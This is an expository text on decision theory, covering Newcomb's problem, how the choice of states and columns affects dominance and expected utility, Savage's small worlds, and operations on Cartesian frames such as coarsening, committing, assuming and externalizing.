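| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column, so it dominates taking one. Suppose the player values money in proportion to the amount. If the probability that the box is full is q whatever she does, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both is better for any q.

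In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) present this table alongside another for the same problem, whose columns represent whether the predictor is right.

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The four worlds are the same as before, but neither row now dominates. If the predictor is right with probability r whatever the player does, taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000r and taking both has an expected value of 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. Taking one box is better whenever r is above 0.5005. When r is 0.99, taking one box has an expected value of 990,000, against 11,000 for taking both.

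A row can therefore dominate in one table and not in another table of the same problem. Schmidtz and Wright conclude that dominance is a good reason to choose a row only if the probability of each column does not depend on the choice. Without this condition, the student could use dominance to justify not studying. But the condition doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because the columns of each table are independent of the choice in a sense that the other table's columns are not.

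| | Columns "full" and "empty" | Columns "right" and "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial independence | yes | yes |
| Causal independence | yes | no |
| Probabilistic independence | no | yes, if the predictor is equally accurate about both choices |

The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the player can't affect whether it is full, but she can affect whether the predictor is right. If the box is full, taking one box makes the prediction correct and taking both makes it wrong. However, her choice is strong evidence about whether the box is full and no evidence about whether the predictor is right.

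The condition in the last cell matters because a predictor can be right 90% of the time in two different senses, an observation Schmidtz and Wright credit to Isaac Levi. Suppose that, out of 1,000 players, the predictor expects 10 to take one box and 9 of them do, and it expects 990 to take both and 891 of them do. Each kind of prediction is right 90% of the time. But 108 players took one box, and only 9 of them found the million. The predictor was right about 8% of the players who took one box and 99.9% of those who took both, so "right" and "wrong" are no longer probabilistically independent of the player's choice either.

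### Four columns

Each column of either table specifies what the opaque box contains for each choice. With two choices and two possible contents, there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible columns, and a single frame can include them all. In the next table, "always" means whichever option the player takes.

| | Always full | Always empty | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
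| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Keeping only "always full" and "always empty" gives the table with columns for the contents of the box, and keeping only "always right" and "always wrong" gives the one with columns for the predictor's accuracy. Garrabrant and colleagues call this operation assuming, because it amounts to assuming that one of the remaining columns holds. If each option leads only to worlds where the player takes it, every frame with these two options and four worlds consists of some of these four columns, apart from duplicates. There are 15 ways to keep at least one of the four.

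If only the "always right" column remains, the player gets the million by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. She can then ensure or prevent the opaque box being full, so she controls whether it is full. If only the "always full" column remains, the opaque box is full whatever she does.

The choice of columns is especially stark if the predictor can't be wrong. Herrmann argues that a model of an agent should contain only what the agent considers possible. If the player is certain that the predictor is right, she can't consider it possible to take both boxes and find the million, or to take one and find nothing. Only the column "always right" avoids both worlds, and in that column taking one box is better.

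According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists reply that a player who takes one box and gets the million would still have done better by taking both, and Howard Sobel argues that making the predictor infallible does not change the problem. On this view, the cell for taking both boxes and finding the million describes what would have happened if the player had chosen differently, so it needn't be a world that she thinks might be actual.

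The four-column frame also shows how much confidence in the "always right" column is enough to justify taking one box. Suppose the player gives each column a probability that does not depend on her choice. "Always full" and "always empty" each favour taking both boxes by $1,000, whereas "always right" favours one box by $999,000 and "always wrong" favours both by $1,001,000. Taking one box therefore has the higher expected utility exactly when

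P(always right) − P(always wrong) > 0.001

If she is 99% sure that her choice makes no difference to the contents and gives the other 1% to "always right", taking one box is better by 9,000. Schmidtz and Wright reach a similar conclusion without this calculation. They would take both boxes if they knew that the choice had no influence on the contents, but only the opaque one if they could not rule out an influence. They would also take both if the opaque box became transparent. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and reply that the choice in the story certainly has no influence, since the predictor has already acted.

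### What Jeffrey's theory can't distinguish

In Jeffrey's theory an act is a set of worlds. The act of taking one box contains the world where the player takes it and it is full and the world where she takes it and it is empty. The act of taking both contains the other two worlds. The rows of all three tables correspond to these same two sets, so for Jeffrey the tables describe one problem. Given that she takes one box, the probability that it is full is 0.99, and given that she takes both, it is 0.01. The desirabilities are

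- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and, as with the student's exam, they come out the same whichever partition one uses.

If the player thinks she is as likely to take one box as both, her probabilities for the four worlds are 0.495 for taking one box and finding the million, 0.495 for taking both and finding only the $1,000, and 0.005 for each of the other two. At least two accounts fit these numbers. In one, the box is either full or empty whichever she chooses, and her choice is a sign of which. In the other, the predictor has a 0.99 probability of being right whichever she chooses and a 0.01 probability of being wrong whichever she chooses, so the contents depend on what she does.

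The two accounts differ only about what would have happened if she had chosen differently. If she takes one box and finds the million, taking both would have given her $1,001,000 if the box was always full, but only $1,000 if the predictor was always right. The columns represent this difference, but no set of the four worlds does. If each world also specified which column holds, "the box is always full" would be a proposition in Jeffrey's algebra. The desirabilities would not change as long as the conditional probabilities of the contents stayed the same, because Jeffrey's formula would still average over the columns using their probabilities given the act.

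Her choices wouldn't necessarily reveal the columns either. Suppose we vary the amount in the transparent box to find when she switches from taking one box to taking both. An evidential decision theorist who thinks the opaque box is full or empty regardless of her choice would switch at $980,000, because taking one box raises the probability of the million from 0.01 to 0.99. Someone who evaluates options by what they would bring about, and who gives "always right" a probability of 0.99 and "always wrong" 0.01, would also switch at $980,000. The two would act the same way at every amount, even though they disagree about whether the choice influences what is in the box.

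### How to choose the columns

Savage's advice is to use states that the acts don't influence. If this means causal influence, the columns in Newcomb's problem should be "full" and "empty", and the player should take both boxes. If the acts must also not be evidence about the states, neither these columns nor "prediction correct" and "prediction incorrect" qualify.

Ellery Eells tried to remove the conflict by arguing that a rational player's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the prediction. Once she knows those beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The columns "full" and "empty" are then probabilistically as well as causally independent of her choice, and Jeffrey's formula also recommends taking both boxes. But then the probability that the box is full can no longer be 0.99 given that she takes one box and 0.01 given that she takes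 both, however good the predictor's record with other people.

Causal decision theorists look for columns that describe what each act would bring about. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) follow a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker and replace the conditional probability in Jeffrey's formula with the probability of a statement such as "if she took both boxes, the opaque box would be full". In the four-column frame, this statement is true in the columns "always full" and "always wrong". Their formula therefore gives each row its ordinary expected utility, using the probabilities of the columns. They hold that the player's choice can't affect the prediction, so only "always full" and "always empty" have nonzero probability, and she should take both boxes.

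This assumes that there is a fact about what the box would contain for each choice. A frame makes a similar assumption, because every cell must contain exactly one world. The assumption is less plausible when an option involves chance. If nobody tosses a coin, it may be neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that David Lewis rejected the assumption about outcomes but accepted a version about chances, on which there is a fact about how likely heads would have been. A frame could represent this by letting each world be a set of chances, or by adding the result of the toss to the columns.

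Lewis's columns are dependency hypotheses, the hypotheses in his formula about how things depend on the agent's acts. *Lecture 3* constructs them from Savage's states by grouping states together when each available act has the same outcome in all of them. In a frame, this merges duplicate columns. The man with the egg therefore has just two columns, a good egg and a rotten one, however many coin tosses his states include.

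Schmidtz and Wright use similar columns for an example based on the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. If the columns are getting cancer and not getting cancer, smoking dominates for anyone who enjoys it. They prefer the columns "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking doesn't cause cancer". A person's decision to smoke clearly doesn't affect which of these is true, and neither option dominates. In the first column he gets cancer only if he smokes, and in the second he avoids it either way. These are two of the four functions from whether he smokes to whether he gets cancer, so the table makes the causal question part of his uncertainty.

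### States built from acts

Savage starts with states and defines acts as functions from states to consequences. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, instead starts with the actions a person could take and the consequences each could have, and defines a state as a function from actions to consequences. The state space consists of all such functions except those the person considers impossible, which Karni calls null. In Newcomb's problem, if we take the contents of the opaque box as the consequences, this gives the four columns above.

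Karni applies the method to Savage's omelet. Breaking the egg into the bowl or into the saucer has two possible consequences each. Throwing it away has only one, because the man never finds out whether the egg was good. That makes 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 states, while Savage has only two. In the two extra states, the egg would look good in the bowl and rotten in the saucer, or the reverse. If the man thinks that inspection never goes wrong, these two states are null, and Savage's good and rotten eggs remain. Karni's point is that Savage builds perfect inspection into the table instead of leaving it to the man's beliefs. In the same way, anyone who draws Newcomb's problem with only "full" and "empty" assumes that "always right" and "always wrong" are null.

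Karni's states also help with Aumann's example of the man whose wife needs an operation. If "she dies" is a state, a constant act that keeps her alive must bring her back from the dead. In Karni's version, the husband is uncertain only about whether the operation would work, and the constant act is an imaginary treatment that would save her even if the operation would not. Such an act is much easier to contemplate, but Karni admits that if she had the imaginary treatment instead of the operation, nobody could settle a bet on whether the operation would have worked.

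The same difficulty arises for any column that specifies what would happen under more than one option. A patient who has surgery at one hospital can't find out how the same surgery would have gone at another. If the player takes only the opaque box and finds the million, she can rule out "always empty" and "always wrong", but she can't tell whether the actual column is "always full" or "always right". Karni wants states to be observable so that people can bet on them, but nobody could settle a bet between these two columns.

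Savage's method of measuring probabilities faces another problem here. His rectangular field includes all 4⁴ = 256 functions from the four columns to the four worlds. But each column allows only two of the four worlds (in "always full", for example, the box can't be empty), so only 2⁴ = 16 of these functions are coherent. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* points out that, in general, once states have an internal structure, some of Savage's acts contradict it. It considers three ways of dealing with these acts and finds that each limits what a person's choices can reveal about her beliefs.

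### Whether frames help

Functional and causal decision theory both tell an agent to consider what would happen under each option, but in Newcomb's problem they fill in a frame's columns differently. *Cheating Death in Damascus* defends functional decision theory, which advises an agent to consider what would happen if her decision algorithm gave a different output. If the predictor works by running a copy of the player's algorithm, a different output would change both her choice and the prediction. The theory therefore favours the column "always right" and advises her to take one box. Causal decision theory counts only what her act physically causes, so it keeps the columns "always full" and "always empty".

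The definition of a frame gives no reason to prefer one set of columns to another. All 15 frames one can make from the four columns satisfy it, including the frame whose only column is "always wrong". Skyrms (1990) points out that applying Jeffrey's theory to a decision takes causal judgement to identify the acts, and more to identify a suitable partition of states. His own version of causal decision theory uses a partition of the factors that the agent can't influence. *Rational Decision Theory*, a dissertation that gives axioms for that version, reports and answers the criticism that one has to judge which states are causally independent of the acts before using the theory. Drawing a frame for Newcomb's problem takes the same judgement. Garrabrant and colleagues use the columns "full" and "empty" without discussing the alternative.

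Not every disagreement about the problem is about columns, either. An evidential decision theorist doesn't need to believe that the predictor is always right. Her values agree with the table for the predictor's accuracy only when the predictor is equally accurate about both choices. In the example of 1,000 players, which uses Levi's distinction, the predictor is right 90% of the time overall. Using 0.9 as a fixed probability in that table gives 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both, while Jeffrey's formula gives about 83,000 and 2,100. Some probabilities for the four columns reproduce Jeffrey's values, but the evidential decision theorist doesn't need to believe them.

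Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the story is underspecified. They represent it with Bayes nets, diagrams of how the probabilities of variables depend on one another, and show that the two recommendations assume incompatible nets for the player's choice and the prediction. On this view, each recommendation is correct for a different problem. This fits the frames well, but causal decision theorists can object that the story does specify that the prediction comes first.

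In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment accepts that Newcomb's problem supports the causal view, but thinks that some examples by the philosopher Arif Ahmed support the evidential view. He proposes evaluating each option at worlds that match the actual one in every fact that the decision doesn't causally affect. This is a rule for what a column should hold fixed, and applying it requires knowing what the decision affects.

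The right columns may also depend on when the player chooses. The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so usually end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Some also accept that, before the predictor acts, it would be rational to become the kind of person who takes one box. The player's options are then dispositions, which influence the prediction. If she is sure to act on her disposition and the predictor is sure to detect it, the only column is "always right", and even a causal decision theorist would choose to be a one-boxer. Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, the same theorist would use the columns "always full" and "always empty" and advise her to take both boxes.

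## Coarser and finer descriptions of one decision

In Newcomb's problem, which option looks best depends on the choice of columns, and it can also depend on how much detail the table includes. Savage's theory is designed for states that leave out nothing relevant, but every real table is simplified. In a section of *The Foundations of Statistics* on what he calls small worlds, Savage asks when a person can rely on a simplified table.

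### Jones buys a car

If Savage's theory is taken literally, a person makes only one decision in her whole life, which is how to live. Savage admits this is unrealistic, and he uses this "grand world" only to work out what an ordinary, isolated decision is.

Savage's example is Jones, who can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price or keep his money. The value of each option depends on things Jones doesn't know, even though its immediate result seems certain. The convertible is more fragile, which is worth putting up with only if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm. He would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the money, and he would be glad to have bought one if prices rose sharply. Owning the convertible is therefore not a consequence in the strict sense. Savage concludes that in everyday decisions, acts with uncertain results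 have to be treated as consequences.

He defines a small world by two choices:

- its states are groups of grand-world states, with each grand-world state in exactly one group;
- its consequences are grand-world acts.

A small-world act assigns one of these consequences to each group, and so determines a grand-world act. The result of that grand-world act in a given state is whatever the consequence assigned to the state's group leads to in that state. Suppose Jones has a lottery ticket whose prize is the convertible. In a grand-world state where the ticket wins and his holiday falls through, the result is a fragile car and no holiday.

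### When the small world misleads

Garrabrant and colleagues ask what guarantees that the best act in a small world is also the best in a larger one. Part of the answer is a matter of definition, because Savage ranks two small-world acts in the same order as the grand-world acts they determine. But Jones can't consult a ranking of the grand world. He has only a probability for each small-world state and a utility for each small-world consequence, and calculating with these may give a different ranking.

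Suppose Jones thinks he has an even chance of getting his holiday, and values the possible prizes as follows.

| | Holiday | No holiday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Sedan | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

He can have one of two tickets. The first gives him the convertible if he gets the holiday and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The second gives him the sedan if he gets the holiday and the convertible otherwise, so it is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5. He should take the first. But if he uses a small world in which a convertible is worth 6 and a sedan 3 whether or not he gets the holiday, he values the first ticket at 3 and the second at 4.5, and wrongly takes the second.

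The small-world calculation gives the correct values if the holiday has a probability of 5/6. The first ticket is then worth 5/6 × 6 = 5 and the second 5/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 6 = 3.5. Once we add enough coin tosses to satisfy P6, Jones's preferences in this small world meet all of Savage's axioms, and Savage's method derives a probability of 5/6 from them, although Jones thinks the chance is 1/2. The method overstates the chance because the prizes are worth five times as much to him if he gets the holiday, just as the husband in Aumann's example bets on his wife's survival because money is useless to him if she dies.

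Savage gives a general formula for this distortion. If h is a better consequence than g, the derived probability of a small-world event B is

Q(B) = P(B) × (average of h − g given B) ÷ (average of h − g overall)

where P is the grand-world probability. For Jones's holiday, with the convertible as h and nothing as g, this is 0.5 × 10 ÷ 6 = 5/6. Savage found it surprising that the utilities always come out right: the average value of a consequence in the grand world serves as its utility in any small world that satisfies the axioms. Only the probabilities can go wrong. He calls a small world that satisfies the axioms a pseudo-microcosm, and a microcosm if its probabilities are also correct.

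For Q to equal P, the average difference in value between any two consequences must be the same given every small-world event. Savage thought a lottery with numbered tickets drawn from a drum clearly meets this condition, because the numbers drawn normally affect a person's life only through the prizes. But he could not find a way to check the condition in general "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Two consequences whose values do not vary across grand-world states would be enough for a check, but identifying them would require already knowing the grand world. He said a conversation with Francesco Brambilla forced him to recognize this. He thought a pseudo-microcosm was unlikely to fool anyone, but called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution".

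### Refining the problem

Many small worlds don't satisfy the axioms. If Jones would rather have the sedan when there is no holiday, his preference between the cars depends on the state, which violates P3. Savage thought one could usually fix this by making the small world somewhat larger. Bradley is less optimistic in *Decision Problems*. In his example, someone is deciding whether to buy health insurance. She draws a table with columns for good and poor health and lists only income in the cells. Income may be worth more to her when she is ill, because she has to pay for things she could otherwise do herself, or less, because she can't enjoy it. She could describe the consequences in more detail until their value no longer depended on her health, but she would then have to include the support of her family and the services available to her, among other things. The added detail also makes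 it harder to say exactly which consequence each act has in each state. Insurance may make her less careful of her health too, so which column she ends up in may depend on her choice.

Jeffrey's theory avoids much of this difficulty. Joyce (2009), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, says it provides "a neat solution to the problem of small worlds". Jones's example suggests how. The proposition "Jones gets the holiday and the convertible" has a desirability of 10, and "he gets the convertible but no holiday" has a desirability of 2, so Jeffrey's formula does not use the convertible's average value of 6 in every cell. Since the formula holds for any partition, dividing either proposition further, for instance by whether it rains on his holiday, leaves the value of the ticket unchanged.

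But the numbers Jones gave before thinking about the details may be inconsistent with those he would give afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues say that Joyce's approach to small worlds concentrates on how a person refines a decision problem. Jones can refine his by dividing up the cases that seem most likely to change his coarse judgements, which tests those judgements without reaching the grand world. If considering the car's fragility would reverse his choice, he should consider it before he buys.

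Causal decision theorists disagree about the same issue. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) reports Joyce's complaint that Lewis's causal decision theory does not apply to the small-world decisions people actually face, and proposes a variant that uses causal models to answer the complaint. Lewis's hypotheses must specify how everything the agent cares about depends on her acts, and Jones's table leaves most of this out.

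Shafer thinks that people construct their probabilities, their preferences and the small worlds in which they form them, and he rejects the idea that a small world is a simplified copy of something larger. On his view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares the decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy is good for Savage's lottery but poor for Jones's holiday, where the value of the prizes depends on the event he is betting on. If Shafer is right, Jones may have no grand-world ranking for his small-world ranking to match. But the two tickets would still be a problem, because Jones can find his mistake by comparing two small tables.

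### Coarsening a frame

Cartesian frames allow this kind of comparison between any two levels of description, neither of which has to be the grand world. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a model that specifies the universe down to its subatomic particles and a set of high-level descriptions of the same universe. A function p maps each detailed world in W to a coarser world in V. Applying p to every cell turns a frame over W into a frame over V. The options and columns stay the same, but if option a in column e led to the world a · e, it now leads to p(a · e).

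Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with someone who can choose whether to ask for chocolate. There may be only oranges, only apples, or chocolate and one of these fruits.

| | Oranges | Apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

No two columns are the same. Now suppose that p records only how much the person enjoys the snack, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate.

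| | Oranges | Apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two columns are now identical, as are the last two, so the frame collapses to two columns, one for fruit alone and one for fruit with chocolate.

The coarser table is enough to choose between the options. If the four columns have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, asking for chocolate is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.7. After the collapse, the two columns have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and asking is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.7 again. Not asking is worth 2 in both tables.

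This works because p merges only worlds that the person values equally. Suppose instead that she values apples at 4, oranges at 2 and chocolate at 3. In the original table, asking is now worth 3.1 and not asking 3.2, so she shouldn't ask. If she still merged apples and oranges into one world called "fruit", she would need a single utility for it. But the fruit she gets is worth about 3.33 on average if she asks, because she then gets fruit only in the first two columns, and 3.2 if she doesn't, so no single utility gives both options their correct values. Jeffrey can assign different desirabilities to "she asks and gets fruit" and "she doesn't ask and gets fruit", whereas in a frame over the coarser worlds, "fruit" is the same world in both rows.

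If a pair of functions is a morphism from one frame to another, it is also a morphism between their coarser versions, because applying p to two equal worlds gives equal results. Equivalent frames remain equivalent, but coarsening can also make non-equivalent frames equivalent, as the umbrella example will show.

### Savage's construction as a frame

We can also express Savage's small worlds in terms of frames by combining the two sets of definitions, though this is not a published result.

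The grand-world frame has all the grand-world acts as its options, the grand-world states as its columns, and the grand-world consequences in its cells. Each small-world act determines a grand-world act, and so a row of this frame. Keeping only those rows gives the small world with its details filled in. Apart from any duplicate rows, the result is the grand-world frame with the agent restricted to some of her options, an operation that Garrabrant and colleagues call committing.

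Jones's three prizes and two states give him 3 × 3 = 9 small-world acts. The best of them, worth 6, gives him the convertible in both states. Suppose he could also wait and hire a convertible if he gets the holiday. He would keep most of his $1,000, so this might be worth 13 to him with the holiday and 0 without it, or 6.5 on average. Hiring is not among the nine acts, so Jones could rank all nine correctly and still buy a car when waiting would have been better. Savage's condition on probabilities addresses only whether the small-world acts are ranked correctly, not whether they include the best available act.

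Garrabrant and colleagues refine a frame with an operation that is close to Savage's construction but not quite the same. A coarse world such as "Jones gets a convertible" doesn't determine the details, so a second frame supplies them. The options of this second frame are the coarse worlds, and its columns are the ways the details could turn out. Jones's table of prizes is a frame of this kind, apart from its column of averages. The refined frame has a column for every pair of an old column and a way of filling in the details.

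For Jones, this produces 2 × 2 = 4 columns, two of them impossible. In one, the ticket pays out as though he had got the holiday, but he has no holiday to use the car on. Savage's construction leaves out such pairs because each grand-world state belongs to only one small-world state. To match it, the modeller has to delete the impossible columns from the refined frame.

With a drum of numbered tickets, nothing has to be deleted, because any draw can occur together with any way the rest of Jones's life might go. This is also the case in which Savage was confident that a small world is a microcosm. But he needed the draw to be statistically independent of what the prizes are worth, and the frame shows only that every combination is possible. If the organisers rigged the draw so that Jones was more likely to win when he was about to go on holiday, the refined frame would be the same, but the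 draw would no longer be independent of the prizes' worth.

### What a person can observe depends on what the worlds record

Coarsening also affects what an agent controls and observes. Rohin Shah gives an example in which the agent is the atmosphere. It can trap sunlight or not, and the ice sheets can melt or not, which gives four detailed worlds. A coarser description calls the world hot if both happen, neutral if only one does and cool if neither does. In the detailed frame, the atmosphere controls whether it traps sunlight. In the coarser frame it controls nothing, although it can ensure that the world is neutral or warmer by trapping sunlight, or prevent it from being hot by not trapping sunlight.

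The atmosphere's options are the same in both frames. An agent can ensure a property of the coarser worlds exactly when it can ensure the corresponding set of detailed worlds, and the same holds for preventing it. Coarsening therefore never changes whether an agent controls a property that both descriptions can express. But "the atmosphere traps sunlight" does not correspond to any set of the coarser worlds, because the atmosphere may or may not trap sunlight in a neutral world.

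Observability also depends on the description, though less obviously. When the worlds record both the weather and the umbrella, the person with the umbrella who can see the weather observes rain. If the worlds leave out the weather, only "umbrella" and "no umbrella" remain.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always | umbrella | umbrella |
| Never | no umbrella | no umbrella |
| Only if it rains | umbrella | no umbrella |
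| Only if it is sunny | no umbrella | umbrella |

Of the four properties, the empty set and the set of both worlds are trivially observable. The other two are having an umbrella and not having one, and she can observe neither because she controls both. She can still look out of the window and act on what she sees, and the last two rows still represent this. But the worlds no longer include whether it is raining, so rain can't be among the things she observes.

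This frame contains all four of Savage's acts, so even having every act available makes events observable only if the worlds include the state as well as the consequence.

Coarsening can also make a property observable. If the worlds record only the weather, every row of the umbrella table is the same, and the frame collapses to a single option. Rain is then observable even for the person who can't see it, but only in the empty sense that it is for the bystander with one option. If the worlds instead record only whether she gets wet, the frame with four options collapses to the frame with two, because always taking the umbrella and taking it only if it rains both keep her dry, while the other two options both get her wet if it rains. Seeing the weather then makes no difference.

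The next table lists what each person observes, apart from the trivial properties.

| What the worlds record | She can't see the weather | She can see the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and umbrella | nothing | whether it rains |
| Umbrella only | nothing | nothing |
| Weather only | whether it rains | whether it rains |
| Whether she gets wet | nothing | nothing |

The last row makes sense if she cares only about getting wet, because she can always take the umbrella and has no use for a window. But with the earlier utilities, seeing the weather was worth 2.5 to her, because she also minded carrying an umbrella in the sun. Anyone who described her decision only in terms of getting wet would conclude that the window was worthless.

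### Whether frames solve the problem

Garrabrant and colleagues hope that frames will help with small worlds, because frames make it easy to move between levels of description. Savage's small worlds combine merging columns, merging worlds and leaving out options. Frames make the problem more precise by separating these three simplifications, so one can work out what each does to a given table.

In one case, when p merges only worlds with the same utility, they guarantee that every option keeps its expected utility whatever the probabilities of the columns are. But knowing that this condition holds requires knowing the utility of every detailed world, which a small world is supposed to make unnecessary.

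When p merges worlds of different value, whether the coarser table still ranks the options correctly depends on how likely each merged world is under each option. A frame has no probabilities, so we can't tell from the frame alone whether the ranking is correct. Jones would have the same frame even if he thought the holiday almost certain, and then using average values would do him little harm.

Another sense of "small world" raises a further difficulty, which probabilities would not help with. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage quoted. In a small world you can always look before you leap, whereas in a large world there are some bridges you can't cross until you come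 to them. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) similarly describes a large world as one in which a person can't anticipate everything that might be relevant.

Coarsening starts with a set of detailed worlds and a function from them to coarser ones, so it requires already having the detailed description. A car dealer who knows that convertibles leak could draw both of Jones's tables and compare them. If it has never occurred to Jones that a roof might leak, he can't write down the worlds missing from his table.

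## Moving the line between agent and environment

Coarsening makes the worlds less detailed but doesn't change the agent's options. Garrabrant also defines four operations that keep the worlds the same and change the agent or its environment. Committing removes some of the agent's options, and assuming removes some of the environment's columns. Externalizing moves part of the agent's choice into the environment, and internalizing does the reverse.

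### Two people and two buttons

Rohin Shah illustrates these ideas with Alice and Bob, who can each press a button or leave it alone. Suppose the worlds differ only in who pressed, so there are four. If we treat the pair as a single agent, it has four options, and the frame has only one column because nothing else affects the result.

| | The only column |
|---|---|
| Both press | both |
| Only Alice presses | only Alice |
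| Only Bob presses | only Bob |
| Neither presses | neither |

If Alice alone is the agent, Bob is part of her environment.

| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | both | only Alice |
| Alice doesn't press | only Bob | neither |

Bob's choice is part of an act in the pair's table and a state in Alice's. The pair controls whether exactly one of them presses, because it can choose "only Alice presses" or "both press". Alice doesn't control this, because the result depends on Bob whichever option she takes. Her table has the same structure as that of the person with the umbrella who can't see the weather, with Bob's button in place of the rain.

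Savage's theory can describe Alice's problem, Bob's problem and the pair's problem, but each has its own states and acts, and the theory has no operation that turns one problem into another. Jeffrey's theory doesn't need such an operation. "Bob presses" is the same set of two worlds whoever is deciding, and the pair's four acts are conjunctions of one of Alice's acts and one of Bob's. But Jeffrey's theory can't express the difference between what the pair controls and what Alice controls.

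### Removing options or columns

In a frame (A, E, ·), committing to a subset A′ of the options gives (A′, E, ·), and assuming a subset E′ of the columns gives (A, E′, ·). Both operations leave the remaining cells unchanged. Assuming is therefore committing applied to the dual frame.

Suppose Bob promises not to press. The pair has now committed to one of two options, "only Alice presses" or "neither presses", and still has one column. Alice gets the same frame if she starts with her own table and assumes that Bob won't press, so we can't tell from the frame whether Bob made a promise or Alice merely guessed.

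Garrabrant uses the assuming operation to deal with an odd result about control. The result appears when a person can see the weather before deciding about her umbrella, and the frame includes a column in which a meteor strikes before she ever exists.

| | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us | m |
| No umbrella | nr | ns | m |
| Umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns | m |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us | m |

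Without the meteor, she controlled four properties, including whether she has an umbrella. Now she controls none, because she can't prevent any property that includes the world m or ensure any property that leaves it out. She can only ensure properties like "if there is no meteor, I have an umbrella". Assuming that there is no meteor removes the meteor's column and restores all four controllable properties.

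In Savage's theory, the meteor would be a state, and every act would need a consequence there. If the consequences are having an umbrella, having none and never existing, the rectangular field contains 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 acts, including the constant act that gives her an umbrella even in the state where she never exists. But all four of her actual options have the same consequence in the meteor state, so by the sure-thing principle it can't affect how she ranks them.

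In Jeffrey's theory, "I have an umbrella" is the set {ur, us}, which doesn't contain m. Its desirability is an average over only those two worlds, so the agent can evaluate the act without assuming that there is no meteor. The loss of control is therefore specific to frames.

### Moving a choice across the line

Externalizing starts with a partition P of the agent's options, which divides its choice into two stages: choosing a part, and then choosing an option within that part. The environment takes over the choice of part. The agent needs an option ready for whichever part the environment picks, so its new options are functions q that select one option from each part. Garrabrant and colleagues write A/P for the set of these functions. The new frame is (A/P, P × E, ⋆), where

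q ⋆ (p, e) = q(p) · e

We can partition Alice and Bob's joint options by what Bob does. One part contains "both press" and "only Bob presses", and the other contains "only Alice presses" and "neither presses". There are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to choose one option from each part.

| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Always press | both | only Alice |
| Never press | only Bob | neither |
| Press only if Bob presses | both | neither |
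| Press only if Bob doesn't | only Bob | only Alice |

Alice has four options instead of two, because the function can select a different action for her in each part. In this frame she observes whether Bob presses and controls whether exactly one of them does. To return to the frame where she can't see Bob's button, we have to commit to the first two rows.

As with the umbrella and the weather, the four options are the full set of Savage's acts, so externalizing creates a small rectangular field. None of these acts would require a miracle here, because the pair could carry out each one if Alice could see what Bob did.

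A companion operation keeps the choice of part with the agent and moves the choice within each part to the environment. Its frame is (P, A/P × E, ⋄), where p ⋄ (q, e) = q(p) · e. With the same partition, the agent is Bob, who has two options, and the columns are Alice's four plans: always press, never press, copy him or do the opposite. These match the four columns in Newcomb's problem, with Bob as the player and Alice as the predictor. Alice responds to Bob because we partitioned the pair's options by what Bob does, and partitioning them by what Alice does would make Bob respond to her.

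Conversely, internalizing gives the agent some of the environment's choices. Given a partition Q of the columns, the agent chooses the part, and the environment still chooses the column within each part. The new frame is (Q × A, E/Q, ⋆), where (x, a) ⋆ r = a · r(x) and r is a function that selects one column from each part x. If we internalize Bob's choice in Alice's two-option table, each part contains a single column, so there is only one such function. The options are the four combinations of Bob's and Alice's choices, and the result is the pair's frame.

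Externalizing Bob's choice again gives Alice four options instead of her original two, so externalizing doesn't always reverse internalizing. Shah explains that this gives another equivalent definition of observability. A property is observable exactly when internalizing whether it holds and then externalizing it gives back the original frame, apart from duplicate rows and columns. For the person who can't see the weather, internalizing and then externalizing whether it rains adds the two plans that depend on the weather.

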